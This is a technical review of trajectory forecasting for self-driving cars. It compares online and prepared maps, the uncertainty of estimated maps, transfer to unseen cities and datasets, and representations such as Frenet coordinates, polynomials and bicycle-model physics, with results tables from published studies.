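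Parked cars and trucks also hide parts of the road. A mapper that processes one moment at a time has to infer what is behind them, while one with a memory, such as StreamMapNet, can use what the cameras recorded before the view was blocked. VectorMapNet has no such memory, so its map can change from one moment to the next. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a vehicle's online map at first lacked an intersection, and the forecast for the car ahead was wrong until the intersection appeared.

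Most of these mappers cover an area 60 m long and 30 m wide, with the vehicle in the centre. The map therefore ends 30 m ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. Even a perfect online map of this size would leave out most of the road needed for a 6-second forecast.

### Forecasts from an estimated map

Liu and colleagues tested whether VectorMapNet's maps were good enough for forecasting. They trained the forecaster mmTransformer on nuScenes with either no map, VectorMapNet's map or the true HD map. The model received 1 second of past motion and predicted six paths for the next 3 seconds.

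| Map | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 1.577 | 19.6% |
| Estimated by VectorMapNet | 0.826 | 1.477 | 18.2% |
| True HD map | 0.779 | 1.390 | 18.0% |

The estimated map provided 53% of the true map's benefit in final error, 64% in average error and 88% in miss rate. Liu and colleagues emphasise the miss rate, but the true map lowered it by only 1.6 percentage points, so a small change in either map's result would alter the 88% considerably.

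A more accurate map does not always produce a better forecast. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, combined four mappers with two forecasters on nuScenes. They measured map quality with mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both the share of drawn lines that are close to a true line and the share of true lines that the mapper found. The forecasts again covered 3 seconds. The table gives their minFDE in metres, with and without information about the map's uncertainty.

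| Mapper | mAP | HiVT, without | HiVT, with | DenseTNT, without | DenseTNT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.9 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| MapTRv2 | 55.4 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.31 | 2.34 |
| MapTRv2 with centre lines | 47.9 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| StreamMapNet | 77.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.74 | 1.65 |

MapTRv2 produces better maps than MapTR, yet both forecasters performed slightly worse with them. Adding lane centre lines helped more than any improvement in mAP, probably because cars follow the middle of a lane rather than its borders. StreamMapNet's mAP may be inflated because Gu and colleagues split nuScenes one way to train it and another way to test it, so some test scenes may have been in its training data.

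DenseTNT even did better with the estimated centre lines (1.35 m) than with the true ones (1.49 m). The mapper sometimes drew several centre lines in one lane, which would usually count as an error, but Gu and colleagues explain that the extra lines gave DenseTNT more end points to choose from.

### Telling the forecaster what is uncertain

An ordinary online map presents a guess about a hidden kerb in the same way as a clearly visible one. Gu and colleagues changed the mappers so that each point v on the map comes with an estimated position μ and a scale b, which expresses how far off the position may be. For each coordinate, the training loss is

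$$\mathcal{L} = \log(2b) + \frac{|v - \mu|}{b}$$

This loss is lowest when b equals the error |v − μ|, because a smaller b increases the second term and a larger b increases the first. The mapper therefore learns to estimate its typical error without labels for it. The forecaster receives the point's position, b and the probability of each line type.

The resulting uncertainty was larger for distant and hidden parts of the road, and for pedestrian crossings at night. In the crossroads example, a forecaster could rely less on a lane divider hidden behind a parked truck and more on the car's own movement.

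Adding map uncertainty brought modest gains for HiVT, lowering its final error by 2 to 5 cm and its miss rate by 7% to 15%. DenseTNT improved with most mappers but had a slightly higher final error with MapTRv2. When the group repeated the test in *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024), uncertainty also raised DenseTNT's final error with MapTR, from 2.07 m to 2.15 m. The benefit for DenseTNT evidently depends on training details.

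That second paper also gave the forecaster the mapper's internal grid of features. With MapTR as the mapper, this lowered the final error from 0.89 m to 0.74 m for HiVT and from 2.07 m to 1.47 m for DenseTNT, much more than uncertainty did. Reducing the grid to lines seems to discard useful information. Some of it may concern traffic, since the grid comes from images that also show other vehicles.

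Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, studied when map uncertainty helps forecasting. They compared how far the vehicle turned in the past 2 seconds with how far it turned in the next 2. In the 52% of scenes with the smallest difference, using uncertainty raised HiVT's final error slightly, from 0.598 m to 0.602 m. It helped when the motion changed, as when a car that has been driving straight turns at a junction. Their system makes one forecast with uncertainty and one without, and a small network weights the two. It also models errors in the two coordinates jointly, which suits a slanted lane border, where the position across the line matters more than the position along it. They report improvements of up to 23.6% over the earlier method.

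*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the forecaster separate estimates of uncertainty about a map line's position and its type. In the paper's examples, forecasts made without this information crossed the road border, and those made with it stayed inside.

### Maps of places the mapper has never seen

These results mostly come from places in the mapper's training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 79% of the validation samples in nuScenes and 45% of those in Argoverse 2 lie within 5 m of a training sample. In one example, MapTR correctly drew a road edge that no camera could see, apparently because it had memorised the map of that place during training.

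They then divided both datasets by location. The table shows MapTRv2's mAP, with the new-city results averaged over several choices of city or district.

| Dataset | Original split | New locations, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, moving to a new street in a familiar city reduced accuracy far more than moving from there to another city or district. Much of the original score must therefore come from memorised places. Using four times as many images from the same drives raised the validation score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 at new locations, which supports this explanation. The loss on Argoverse 2 is smaller, probably because its recordings cover more than three times as much ground.

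VectorMapNet has the same weakness. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *MapLightning* that its mAP on nuScenes is 40.9 with the original split and 14.0 at new locations. The forecasting test by Liu and colleagues probably used maps of mostly familiar places, so the 53% figure is likely too optimistic for a new street.

Newer mappers are better but still lose much of their accuracy at new locations. MapLightning, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, scores 77.7 on the original nuScenes split and 35.3 at new locations. On Argoverse 2 the figures are 78.0 and 63.3. These scores cover only borders, dividers and crossings, so they don't measure whether a mapper links the right lanes. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such simple elements have made the older benchmarks too easy. On its own dataset, which also tests how map elements connect, mappers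 still fall far short of a complete 3D map.

Zheng and colleagues also trained HiVT on the estimated maps, with uncertainty included. The forecasting test apparently uses the same split by location, so both the mapper and the forecaster would be tested on streets that were not in their training data.

| Mapper, with uncertainty | mAP at new locations | HiVT minFDE (m) | HiVT miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
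| MapTR | 12.2 | 0.952 | 12.9% |
| StreamMapNet | 10.9 | 0.981 | 14.1% |
| MapTRv2 | 18.0 | 0.958 | 12.7% |
| MapLightning | 32.4 | 0.914 | 11.7% |

With the three older mappers, HiVT's final error is 18% to 23% higher than Gu and colleagues measured on the original split. The test scenes differ, so unfamiliar streets may not be the only reason. The forecasts still worsened much less than the maps, as the mAP of MapTR and MapTRv2 fell by about 70%. Over 3 seconds, a car's past motion can often make up for a poor map.

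Gu and colleagues could add uncertainty estimates to MapTR and MapTRv2 without making the maps worse, but at new locations the estimates lowered the models' mAP by 6.8 and 8.7 points, respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the new loss function gives too little weight to highly uncertain points, which the mapper most needs to improve.

Tests in a new city mostly use end-to-end systems and score the vehicle's own planned path. Like Argoverse 2, the standard nuScenes test uses the same cities for training and testing, as *CityGen* (2026) notes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the planner SparseDrive only in Boston. The planner's average path error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 m and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. *RoCA* (2025) reports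 a baseline error of only 0.544 m for the same planner and the same move from Boston to Singapore, so the absolute figures depend heavily on how each paper trains and scores the planner.

An error in an end-to-end system can come from the online map, the detection of other vehicles, the forecast or the plan. To find out whether mapping and forecasting errors compound, researchers would have to make each part unfamiliar separately, using the same test recordings:

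$$I = E_{\text{both new}} - E_{\text{mapper new}} - E_{\text{forecaster new}} + E_{\text{neither new}}$$

If I is positive, the error rises by more when the city is new to both the mapper and the forecaster than the sum of the increases when it is new to only one of them. Suppose the error is 1.0 m when the city is familiar to both, 1.2 m when it is new only to the mapper, 1.5 m when it is new only to the forecaster and 2.0 m when it is new to both. The separate increases add up to 0.7 m and the combined increase is 1.0 m, so I is 0.3 m. This could happen if an unfamiliar city makes the forecaster rely on the map where the map is worst.

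### Adding a navigation map

A navigation map can show road that is hidden behind a truck or beyond the range of the cameras. *Leveraging SD Map to Augment HD Map-based Trajectory Prediction* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses one to supplement an imperfect online map. Its framework, SATP, feeds the navigation map into an existing forecaster the same way the forecaster already uses its HD map. For example, a model that applies attention to HD lanes would also apply it to navigation roads.

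The two maps often don't line up, because either map may be wrong or the vehicle may misjudge its position. A network called AlignNet therefore extracts features from the points of the maps and predicts a rotation by an angle φ and a shift t. Each point x on the navigation map then moves to

$$x' = R(\varphi)\,x + t$$

where R(φ) is the rotation. This can correct a misjudged position or heading, which displaces the whole map at once. It cannot add a missing road, repair a wrong link or move one misplaced street without moving all the others.

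Dong and colleagues report improvements of up to 25% with online maps, and some benefit even with true HD maps. The 25% figure is the largest gain across several forecasters and tests, so a typical gain is smaller.

Additional maps can also introduce errors. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a mapper that combines sensor data with a navigation map and sometimes leaves out roads that the sensors detect but the navigation map lacks. When the researchers deleted more than 70% of the navigation map's lines, the mapper performed worse than with no navigation map. Randomly deleting 10% of the lines during training made the mapper more robust and reduced its performance only slightly when the navigation map was complete. Voloshyn and colleagues added a classifier to their route-based forecaster to guard against corrupted or incorrect routes.

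### Damaged and outdated maps

Deleting parts of the map can greatly increase a forecaster's errors. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) removed up to 10% of the map locations near the true path. The errors of DenseTNT and another forecaster, PRIME, grew several-fold, while those of the paper's own model rose by 20% to 30%. That model also uses sideways movements that do not come from the map, so it still has options when a lane is missing. The test is harsh because it deletes the part of the map that the car is about to use.

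*Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) reports that losing all road information was one of the three most harmful faults when forecasters ran in a vehicle.

Real changes are harder to study because they are rare. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, searched thousands of hours of recordings from a self-driving fleet in six American cities. Their dataset, part of the Argoverse family, contains 1,043 drives, of which more than 200 include a real change to lanes or crosswalks. They also divided the cities into 30 m by 30 m squares and counted how many changed within five months. The share ranged from 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto to about 7 in 1,000 in Pittsburgh. At Pittsburgh's rate, about 1.6% of the squares would change in a year.

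A vehicle entering a square had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding such a change. If it crosses one square every 30 m, it would encounter a change about every 540 km. A fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 200 km a day would have about 370 encounters a day. Lambert and Hays counted only permanent changes, so temporary ones such as roadworks would add to this.

Researchers can use the dataset to test whether software detects an outdated map, but not to measure how much a better map would help. *Mind the map!* (2023) points out that the dataset records whether the old map still fits but doesn't include the new one. Measuring how much an outdated map worsens forecasts would require the old map, the new map and the tracks of the road users. Researchers therefore mostly use artificial map faults, which show how a model reacts to a fault but not how often such faults occur.

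### Relying on a prepared map or doing without

The main argument for a prepared HD map is that its accuracy doesn't depend on what the vehicle can see or where its software was trained. It covers the road behind the truck and beyond the next bend, and its makers can check the links between lanes before any car uses them. It also seldom goes out of date. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the average error. If a share q of the map is outdated, the prepared map gives the better average as long as

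$$q\,(E_{\text{outdated}} - E_{\text{true}}) < E_{\text{online}} - E_{\text{true}}$$

In the VectorMapNet test, the final error was 1.39 m with the true map and 1.48 m with the online map. With q at 0.7%, the highest rate Lambert and Hays found over five months, the online map would be better on average only if the error on changed roads exceeded 13.8 m, which is very large for a 3-second forecast. This calculation ignores errors in the vehicle's position and assumes that traffic is equal across the map.

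Cost, coverage and rare failures are therefore stronger arguments against prepared maps than average accuracy is. A vehicle that needs an HD map can't leave the mapped area. If the map of a junction is out of date, it can cause the same error in every car in the fleet until someone corrects it, whereas an online map's errors often disappear as the car gets closer.

Waymo maps an area in detail before its vehicles drive there without a human driver, while Tesla and Wayve present their systems as able to drive without HD maps. These are descriptions of the companies' designs, and none of the measurements above compares their vehicles with each other.

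A vehicle with a prepared map still needs to detect when the road no longer matches it. If it could do this reliably, it could use the prepared map almost everywhere and switch to its online map at the few places that have changed. Lambert and Hays trained detectors for this task on artificially altered maps, because real changes were too rare. The detectors also worked on real changes, but performed considerably worse because the real examples differed from the artificial ones.

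## Describing motion relative to the road

A correct map alone does not make motion on an unfamiliar road easy to predict. On the artificially bent roads, the forecasters had an accurate map of every new bend, but many of their predicted paths still left the road. One remedy is to describe a car's position by its distance along a lane and its sideways offset from that lane. A car that keeps to its lane then has almost the same coordinates on a straight road, on a bend and in a roundabout. Because the map supplies the lane's shape, the model has to learn only how cars move along lanes.

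This is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model's design that shapes what it learns from limited data. The assumption here is that drivers follow lanes. Most do, but when one does not, the new coordinates can make simple motion look strange.

### Frenet coordinates

Distance along a lane and offset from it are called Frenet coordinates, after a French mathematician who studied curves in the 19th century. Let γ(s) be the point s metres along the lane's centre line, **t** the direction of the lane at that point and **n** the direction 90 degrees to its left. A position x near the lane is then

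$$x = \gamma(s) + d\,\mathbf{n}(s)$$

To convert a position, software finds the nearest point on the centre line. The distance along the line to that point is s, and the offset is d = (x − γ(s)) · **n**(s), which is positive on the left.

The benefit appears when the car moves. The curvature κ is 1/R in a left-hand bend of radius R and zero on a straight road. In a bend, **n** turns as s grows, changing by −κ**t** per metre. Differentiating the position with respect to time gives

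$$\dot{x} = \dot{s}\,(1 - \kappa d)\,\mathbf{t} + \dot{d}\,\mathbf{n}$$

When a car moves parallel to the lane at speed v, s therefore grows at a rate of v/(1 − κd). On the centre line, d is zero, so s grows at speed v regardless of the curvature.

Suppose two cars circle different roundabouts at 8 m/s for 3 seconds, each on the centre line of its lane:

| Radius (m) | Ahead of the start (m) | To the side (m) | Along the lane (m) | Offset (m) |
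|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 24 | 0 |
| 25 | 20.5 | 10.7 | 24 | 0 |

The two end points are 7.3 m apart in ordinary coordinates, so a model that has memorised one roundabout will be wrong at the other. The two movements are identical in Frenet coordinates because both cars have moved 24 m along their lanes with no sideways offset. The same would be true of a car circling clockwise in London.

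The road's shape still matters, because drivers slow down for tight bends. At 8 m/s, the sideways acceleration v²/R is 4.3 m/s² on the smaller roundabout and 2.6 m/s² on the larger one. A driver who accepts only 2.6 m/s² would take the smaller roundabout at 6.2 m/s and cover about 19 m instead of 24 m in the same time. A model that receives only s and d cannot predict this difference, so it also needs the curvature of the lane ahead.

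Maps usually store a centre line as points joined by straight segments. If the nearest segment starts at p and its direction is the unit vector **u**, a car at x is (x − p) · **u** metres along it, and s is that distance plus the length of all earlier segments. On the outside of a corner between two segments, there are positions from which no perpendicular meets either segment. Ye and colleagues assign these positions to the corner. Several positions can then share the same coordinates, but the average error after converting back is less than a tenth of a millimetre.

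### Unfamiliar road shapes in Argoverse 1

Ye and colleagues use Frenet coordinates as a step before an existing forecaster, so the forecaster's design need not change. First, the software must choose one centre line as the reference. For each candidate line j, let $\tilde{x}^j_t$ be the point on it nearest to the car's past position $x_t$, and let $\Delta^j$ be the shift that would move the line onto the car's present position. The software picks the line with the highest

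$$S^j = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert x_t - \tilde{x}^j_t \rVert\right]^{-1} + \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert x_t - (\tilde{x}^j_t + \Delta^j) \rVert\right]^{-1}$$

The first term is large for a line close to the past track, and the second is large for one shaped like the track. The software then converts every position to coordinates relative to the road, with s set to zero at the start of the track.

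To test this, Ye and colleagues described each Argoverse 1 recording by 21 features, such as how sharply its lanes bend. They reduced these to two numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the recordings into ten groups. Seven groups supplied 143,202 training and 35,800 validation examples. The other three, with 66,412 examples, were used only to test the models on unfamiliar roads. The models predicted the next 3 seconds of motion from the previous 2. The table gives the minFDE in metres for the best of six paths.

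| Model | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, unfamiliar | Frenet, familiar | Frenet, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN + MAP | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| LSTM ED + MAP | 4.42 | 4.73 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

With Frenet coordinates, HiVT's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar roads shrinks from 14.5% to 1.9%, and LaneGCN's from 5.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy on those roads improves by 9% for HiVT and 3% for LaneGCN, which had lost less to begin with. The small remaining losses also suggest that traffic in the unfamiliar groups is not much harder to predict, since harder traffic would have raised the error with either kind of coordinates.

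Describing motion relative to the road increases error on familiar roads. Ye and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the model can no longer benefit from details specific to the training roads. The error rises by at most 2.4% for the strong models, but by 24% for NN + MAP.

It is less certain how unfamiliar the test roads were. K-means always divides points into groups that do not overlap, even if the roads vary continuously, so the lack of overlap that Ye and colleagues point out in their plot of ten groups does not show how different the groups are. All the recordings come from Miami and Pittsburgh, with the same sensors and map format. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Frenet coordinates help with new road shapes, but it does not test a new city.

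### Predicting along every candidate lane

Choosing one reference lane from the past track is risky before a junction, where the track may fit several routes equally well. GoalNet, developed at Uber's self-driving unit, instead considers every route. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* describes these steps:

1. Find all lanes within 2 m of the car's centre and follow their links for 80 m, which is how far a car travels in 6 seconds at 30 mph. Each possible route becomes a candidate path.
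2. Describe each path as a straightened strip, 80 m long and 4 m wide, that records the curvature, signs, traffic lights and nearby vehicles.
3. Extend the car's present motion using its speed and acceleration, and convert the result to each path's Frenet coordinates. If the offset soon becomes large, the car is probably not following that path.
4. Give each path a probability and predict the car's motion along it, in one version or two. The second version allows for a driver who speeds up or slows down.

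The number of paths GoalNet predicts depends on the junction. Its simpler version produces 2.8 on average, whereas the MultiPath forecaster always produces 64.

GoalNet loses little accuracy in a new city, as the table shows. The errors are averages over 6 seconds for the most likely path.

| Model | Training city (m) | New city (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalNet | 2.59 | 2.62 | +1.2% |
| MTP | 2.66 | 2.89 | +8.7% |
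| MultiPath | 2.86 | 3.30 | +15.4% |

GoalNet's lead over MTP is 0.07 m in the training city and 0.27 m in the new one. No model was trained in the new city, so it is unclear how much accuracy each forecaster lost because the roads were unfamiliar. The comparison between the three forecasters is still fair because they were all tested on the same recordings.

The coordinates may not account for all of the improvement. MTP and MultiPath received the map as an image and based their final predictions on a 40 m by 40 m crop around the car, although the features in that crop could carry some information from further away. GoalNet received 80 m of road along each path.

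Removing components from GoalNet one at a time shows more clearly what the coordinates contribute. On turns, predicting in Frenet coordinates instead of ordinary ones reduced the average sideways error of the most likely path from 1.35 m to 1.14 m, but the error along the path only from 2.89 m to 2.79 m. This is expected, since the lane largely determines a car's sideways position but not its speed. However, GoalNet's developers did not repeat this test in the new city, so the results do not show which component made GoalNet transfer well.

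### Describing gaps in traffic

A forecaster can also describe surrounding traffic relative to lanes. Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka (2020), in *Scenario-Transferable Semantic Graph Reasoning for Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Prediction*, built a model around the gaps that a car could enter. A gap is usually between two vehicles, but its front can also be a stop line. The model receives each gap's length and direction, the speed and acceleration of both ends, and their distance from a reference point, such as the place where two lanes merge. A graph connects the gaps, and a network predicts which one the car will enter, where and when.

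In this description, a driver waiting at a roundabout resembles one waiting to turn onto a main road. Both must either enter ahead of an approaching car or wait for the next gap. Hu and colleagues trained the model at a roundabout with eight arms and tested it at a T-intersection without traffic lights, both from the INTERACTION dataset. They compared it with the same model trained at the T-intersection.

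| Prediction at the T-intersection | Trained at the roundabout | Trained at the T-intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Error in the time of entry | 2.12 s | 1.49 s |
| Error in the gap's position | 4.24 m | 2.67 m |
| Error in the car's position relative to the gap | 4.87 m | 1.41 m |

Predictions of which gap the car would choose transferred almost perfectly, but predictions of where and when it would enter did not. The timing error was about three and a half times the local model's. Hu and colleagues call the transferred model's performance desirable and say both position errors rose by 2 m, but their results show rises of 1.6 m and 3.5 m. The forecasters that were moved from Argoverse 2 to German roundabouts similarly predicted who would go first far better than they predicted positions.

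Two features of the test affect these figures in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues gave the model the car's true route, which removes the hardest part of many junction forecasts. They also split the T-intersection data at random, so the local model may have trained on moments just before or after those in the test. If so, the local errors would be too low and the added error from transfer too high.

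### Roads and paths as polynomials

Frenet coordinates remove the road's shape from a car's motion. Another approach keeps the shape but limits how much detail the model can receive or predict. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, introduced a forecaster called Everything Polynomial (EP), which describes each lane segment as a cubic curve:

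$$\gamma(u) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{3}{k}\, u^k (1-u)^{3-k}\, \omega_k, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

The control points ω₀ and ω₃ are the ends of the segment, while ω₁ and ω₂ determine how it bends. A segment therefore takes eight numbers, however many points the original map used. Waymo's segments are longer than Argoverse 2's, so the software repeatedly splits them in half until each curve fits to within 0.1 m.

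EP represents the car's last 5 seconds of motion as a polynomial of degree 5. It then predicts the car's position, velocity and acceleration 3 and 6 seconds ahead. Together with the present position, these give seven conditions, exactly enough to determine a polynomial of degree 6 for the future motion.

A smooth curve cannot reproduce the small jumps that tracking errors cause from one moment to the next, so the model can't learn patterns in those jumps that are specific to one company's sensors. EP has about 0.35 million parameters, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet.

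Yao and colleagues tested the models on Argoverse 2 and Waymo after matching the two datasets. Every model received 5 seconds of past motion, and the scores cover the next 4.1 seconds, the longest span both datasets allow. EP has two main versions, which differ in how they learn from road users other than the one being scored. EP-F predicts one path for each of these others, from the viewpoint of the scored road user. EP-Q, like QCNet, predicts several paths for each, from that road user's own viewpoint, and gives all of them equal weight.

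Of the main models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the smallest and had the largest error on that dataset, but it lost the least accuracy when tested on Waymo. Its final error on Waymo for the single most likely path was the lowest, at 2.94 m, compared with 3.37 m for QCNet, 3.45 m for EP-F and 4.34 m for Forecast-MAE. For the best of six paths, QCNet was still more accurate on Waymo, with an error of 1.02 m against EP-Q's 1.15 m.

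Both the polynomials and the training method contributed. Without any training on other road users, the final error of the most likely path rose by 36% for EP, 57% for Forecast-MAE and 72% for QCNet. In the move to Waymo, EP-Q's error rose by 4% and EP-F's by 35%. These two models are nearly the same size and use the same polynomials, so the difference between them must come from training.

Model size alone does not explain the result either. When Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 0.41 million parameters, its six-path errors on Waymo were higher than EP-Q's.

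Adding mirrored copies of the training scenes lowered EP-F's one-path final error on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 m to 2.50 m but raised it on Waymo from 3.45 m to 3.53 m. The differences are small, but they show that extra training examples can improve a benchmark score without improving transfer.

### Does Waymo data transfer well or badly?

In 2025, Yao and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on Waymo, which provided more than twice as many examples. They expected better transfer but reported that all the models transferred poorly to Argoverse 2. EP-Q still did best. The poor transfer seems to contradict *UniTraj*, which ranked Waymo as the best training source.

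Much of the contradiction comes from how the errors are compared. Yao and colleagues compare a model's error on the new dataset with its error on its training dataset, so any difference in difficulty between the two test sets affects the result. Their published results also allow a fairer comparison on a single test set. The table gives both comparisons as the percentage rise in minFDE for the best of six paths.

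| Model | Argoverse 2 to Waymo: against own home score | Argoverse 2 to Waymo: against Waymo-trained version | Waymo to Argoverse 2: against own home score | Waymo to Argoverse 2: against Argoverse-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 45 | 46 | 74 | 73 |
| Forecast-MAE | 94 | 85 | 65 | 73 |
| EP-F | 59 | 67 | 62 | 54 |
| EP-Q | 25 | 43 | 49 | 30 |

When measured on the same test set, all of the four models except QCNet lose less performance moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. Yao and colleagues limited QCNet's Waymo training to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements so that it would fit into memory. This limit may have weakened the model.

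The choice of comparison matters even more for EP-Q's most likely path. The version trained on Argoverse 2 had about the same average error on Waymo (1.14 m) as on Argoverse 2 (1.16 m), but its error on Waymo was 39% higher than that of the version trained on Waymo (0.82 m). When the version trained on Waymo was tested on Argoverse 2, its error was 78% higher than on Waymo, but only 26% higher than that of the version trained on Argoverse 2.

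This comparison is imperfect because the Argoverse models learned to predict 6 seconds ahead and the Waymo models only 4.1. It still suggests that Waymo is not an unusually poor source of training data.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses that remain. The first concerns the length of the input. Waymo selected its scenes for difficult behaviour after the first 1.1 seconds, so with 5 seconds of input, a car may already have turned or braked before the forecast begins. To check this, they compared how far each car moved with how far it would have gone at constant velocity:

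$$q = \frac{R\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})}{\lVert v_{\text{start}} \rVert \cdot 4.1\ \text{s}}$$

R rotates the movement so that the first component of q measures forward motion. A car that keeps its speed and direction has q = (1, 0). In the Waymo data, the values of q spread more widely around (1, 0) when the forecast started after 1.1 seconds of input than after 5 seconds, so the longer input had made the training task easier.

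*UniTraj* gave its models only 2 seconds of past motion, which leaves more of the difficult behaviour to predict. This may be one reason its Waymo-trained models transferred better to other datasets. *UniTraj* and *RetroMotion* also scored 6-second forecasts on Argoverse 2, so their errors are not comparable with errors over 4.1 seconds.

The second explanation is that Argoverse 2's tracks are noisier than Waymo's, so a model trained on Waymo encounters errors in Argoverse 2 that were rare in its training data. Adding known amounts of noise to the Waymo tracks would test this, but Yao and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

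### Building in how cars move

The mechanics of a car are the same in every city, which suggests another inductive bias. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, used the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

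Here θ is the heading, v is the speed, δ is the steering angle, L is the distance between the axles, and a is the acceleration. Six small networks each estimate how heading and speed will change, and a solver turns the estimates into six rough paths. Attention layers then adjust these paths to fit the map and the traffic.

The model is also designed to separate general map features from local ones. During training, it makes one forecast with all the map features and another with half of them replaced by random numbers. A penalty keeps the two forecasts close, so the remaining half has to contain the information that matters for forecasting. But this procedure doesn't identify which features are useful across cities. In the first experiment, all the training scenes came from Pittsburgh, so a feature that was useful only there could still end up in the half that the model keeps.

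Zong and colleagues tested two transfers without further training. In the first, the models trained on 35,058 Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan, then made forecasts for nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore. In the second, they trained on a random tenth of Waymo, about 49,000 scenes, then made forecasts for nuPlan. The table gives the minFDE in metres after 6 seconds, averaged over three training runs.

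| Model | Pittsburgh to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided model | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| Wayformer | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| AutoBot | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| MTR | 3.24 | 2.13 |

The physics-guided model's error is 16% lower than Wayformer's after training in one city, but only 4% lower after training on Waymo, which covers six cities. The amounts of training data are similar, so the ordinary models may have learned much of what the physics adds from Waymo's greater variety. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the test sets also differ.

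The 16% figure is also uncertain. When Zong and colleagues removed parts of the model to measure their effect, they listed the complete model's error on the same transfer as 2.01 m, not 2.21 m. This 0.20 m difference is about half the lead over Wayformer. Removing either the physics or the separation of map features gave errors of 2.53 m and 2.65 m, both close to Wayformer's.

Pretraining is an alternative that builds in fewer assumptions about driving. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) first trains a forecaster to reconstruct hidden pieces of tracks and lanes. In tests across datasets, this lowered brier-minFDE by 11.8% compared with the same model without pretraining. Such methods do not always help. In the Pittsburgh test, Forecast-MAE, which also learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the scene, had an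 error of 2.67 m, slightly above Wayformer's. A similar method, RMP, had an error of 3.46 m. Zong and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained this way on a single dataset can still learn patterns specific to that dataset.

### When the car does not follow the lane

The bicycle model still applies to a car that leaves its lane, but Frenet coordinates become less useful. Suppose that the reference lane runs straight ahead and that a car drives 15.7 m in one of four ways:

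| What the car does | Along the lane (m) | Offset (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the lane | 15.7 | 0 |
| Moves into the next lane, 3.5 m away | About 15.3 | 3.5 |
| Makes a quarter turn with a radius of 10 m | 10 | 10 |
| Makes a U-turn with a radius of 5 m | 0 | 10 |

A lane change remains easy to describe. After the quarter turn, the car drives at a right angle to the reference lane, so its distance along that lane stops growing and its offset from it increases with every metre. The model would have to learn this as a separate kind of movement, although relative to the turning lane it is ordinary driving with no offset.

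The opposite mistake causes more distortion. If the reference lane turns right with a radius of 10 m but the car drives 30 m straight ahead, the car's coordinates are 12.5 m along the lane and 21.6 m to the side. Either mistake can occur with the method of Ye and colleagues. Before a junction, the straight lane and the turning lane may share a centre line, and the car's past track then fits both equally well.

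GoalNet avoids this choice by keeping both routes, but the correct lane still has to be among its candidates. If the map is displaced by 2 m, as in the earlier crossroads example, the centre of the car's true lane is at the edge of GoalNet's 2 m search radius, while the centre of the neighbouring lane is only 1.5 m away. A slightly larger error could remove the correct route from the candidates.

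How a U-turn is described depends on whether the map contains a path for it. If it does, the car moves forward along that path. But at the centre of a tight turn, d equals the radius and 1 − κd is zero, so every point on the arc is equally near and s has no single value. If a driver cuts well inside the mapped line, a small change in position can therefore produce a large jump in s. If the map has no such path, the car appears to move sideways and then backwards.

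Parking lots often have no lanes to use as a reference, and the tests described here provide little evidence about parking. GoalNet's training and test data exclude parked cars, and its test also excludes cars that moved less than 1 m in 6 seconds. Hu and colleagues leave out parking areas.

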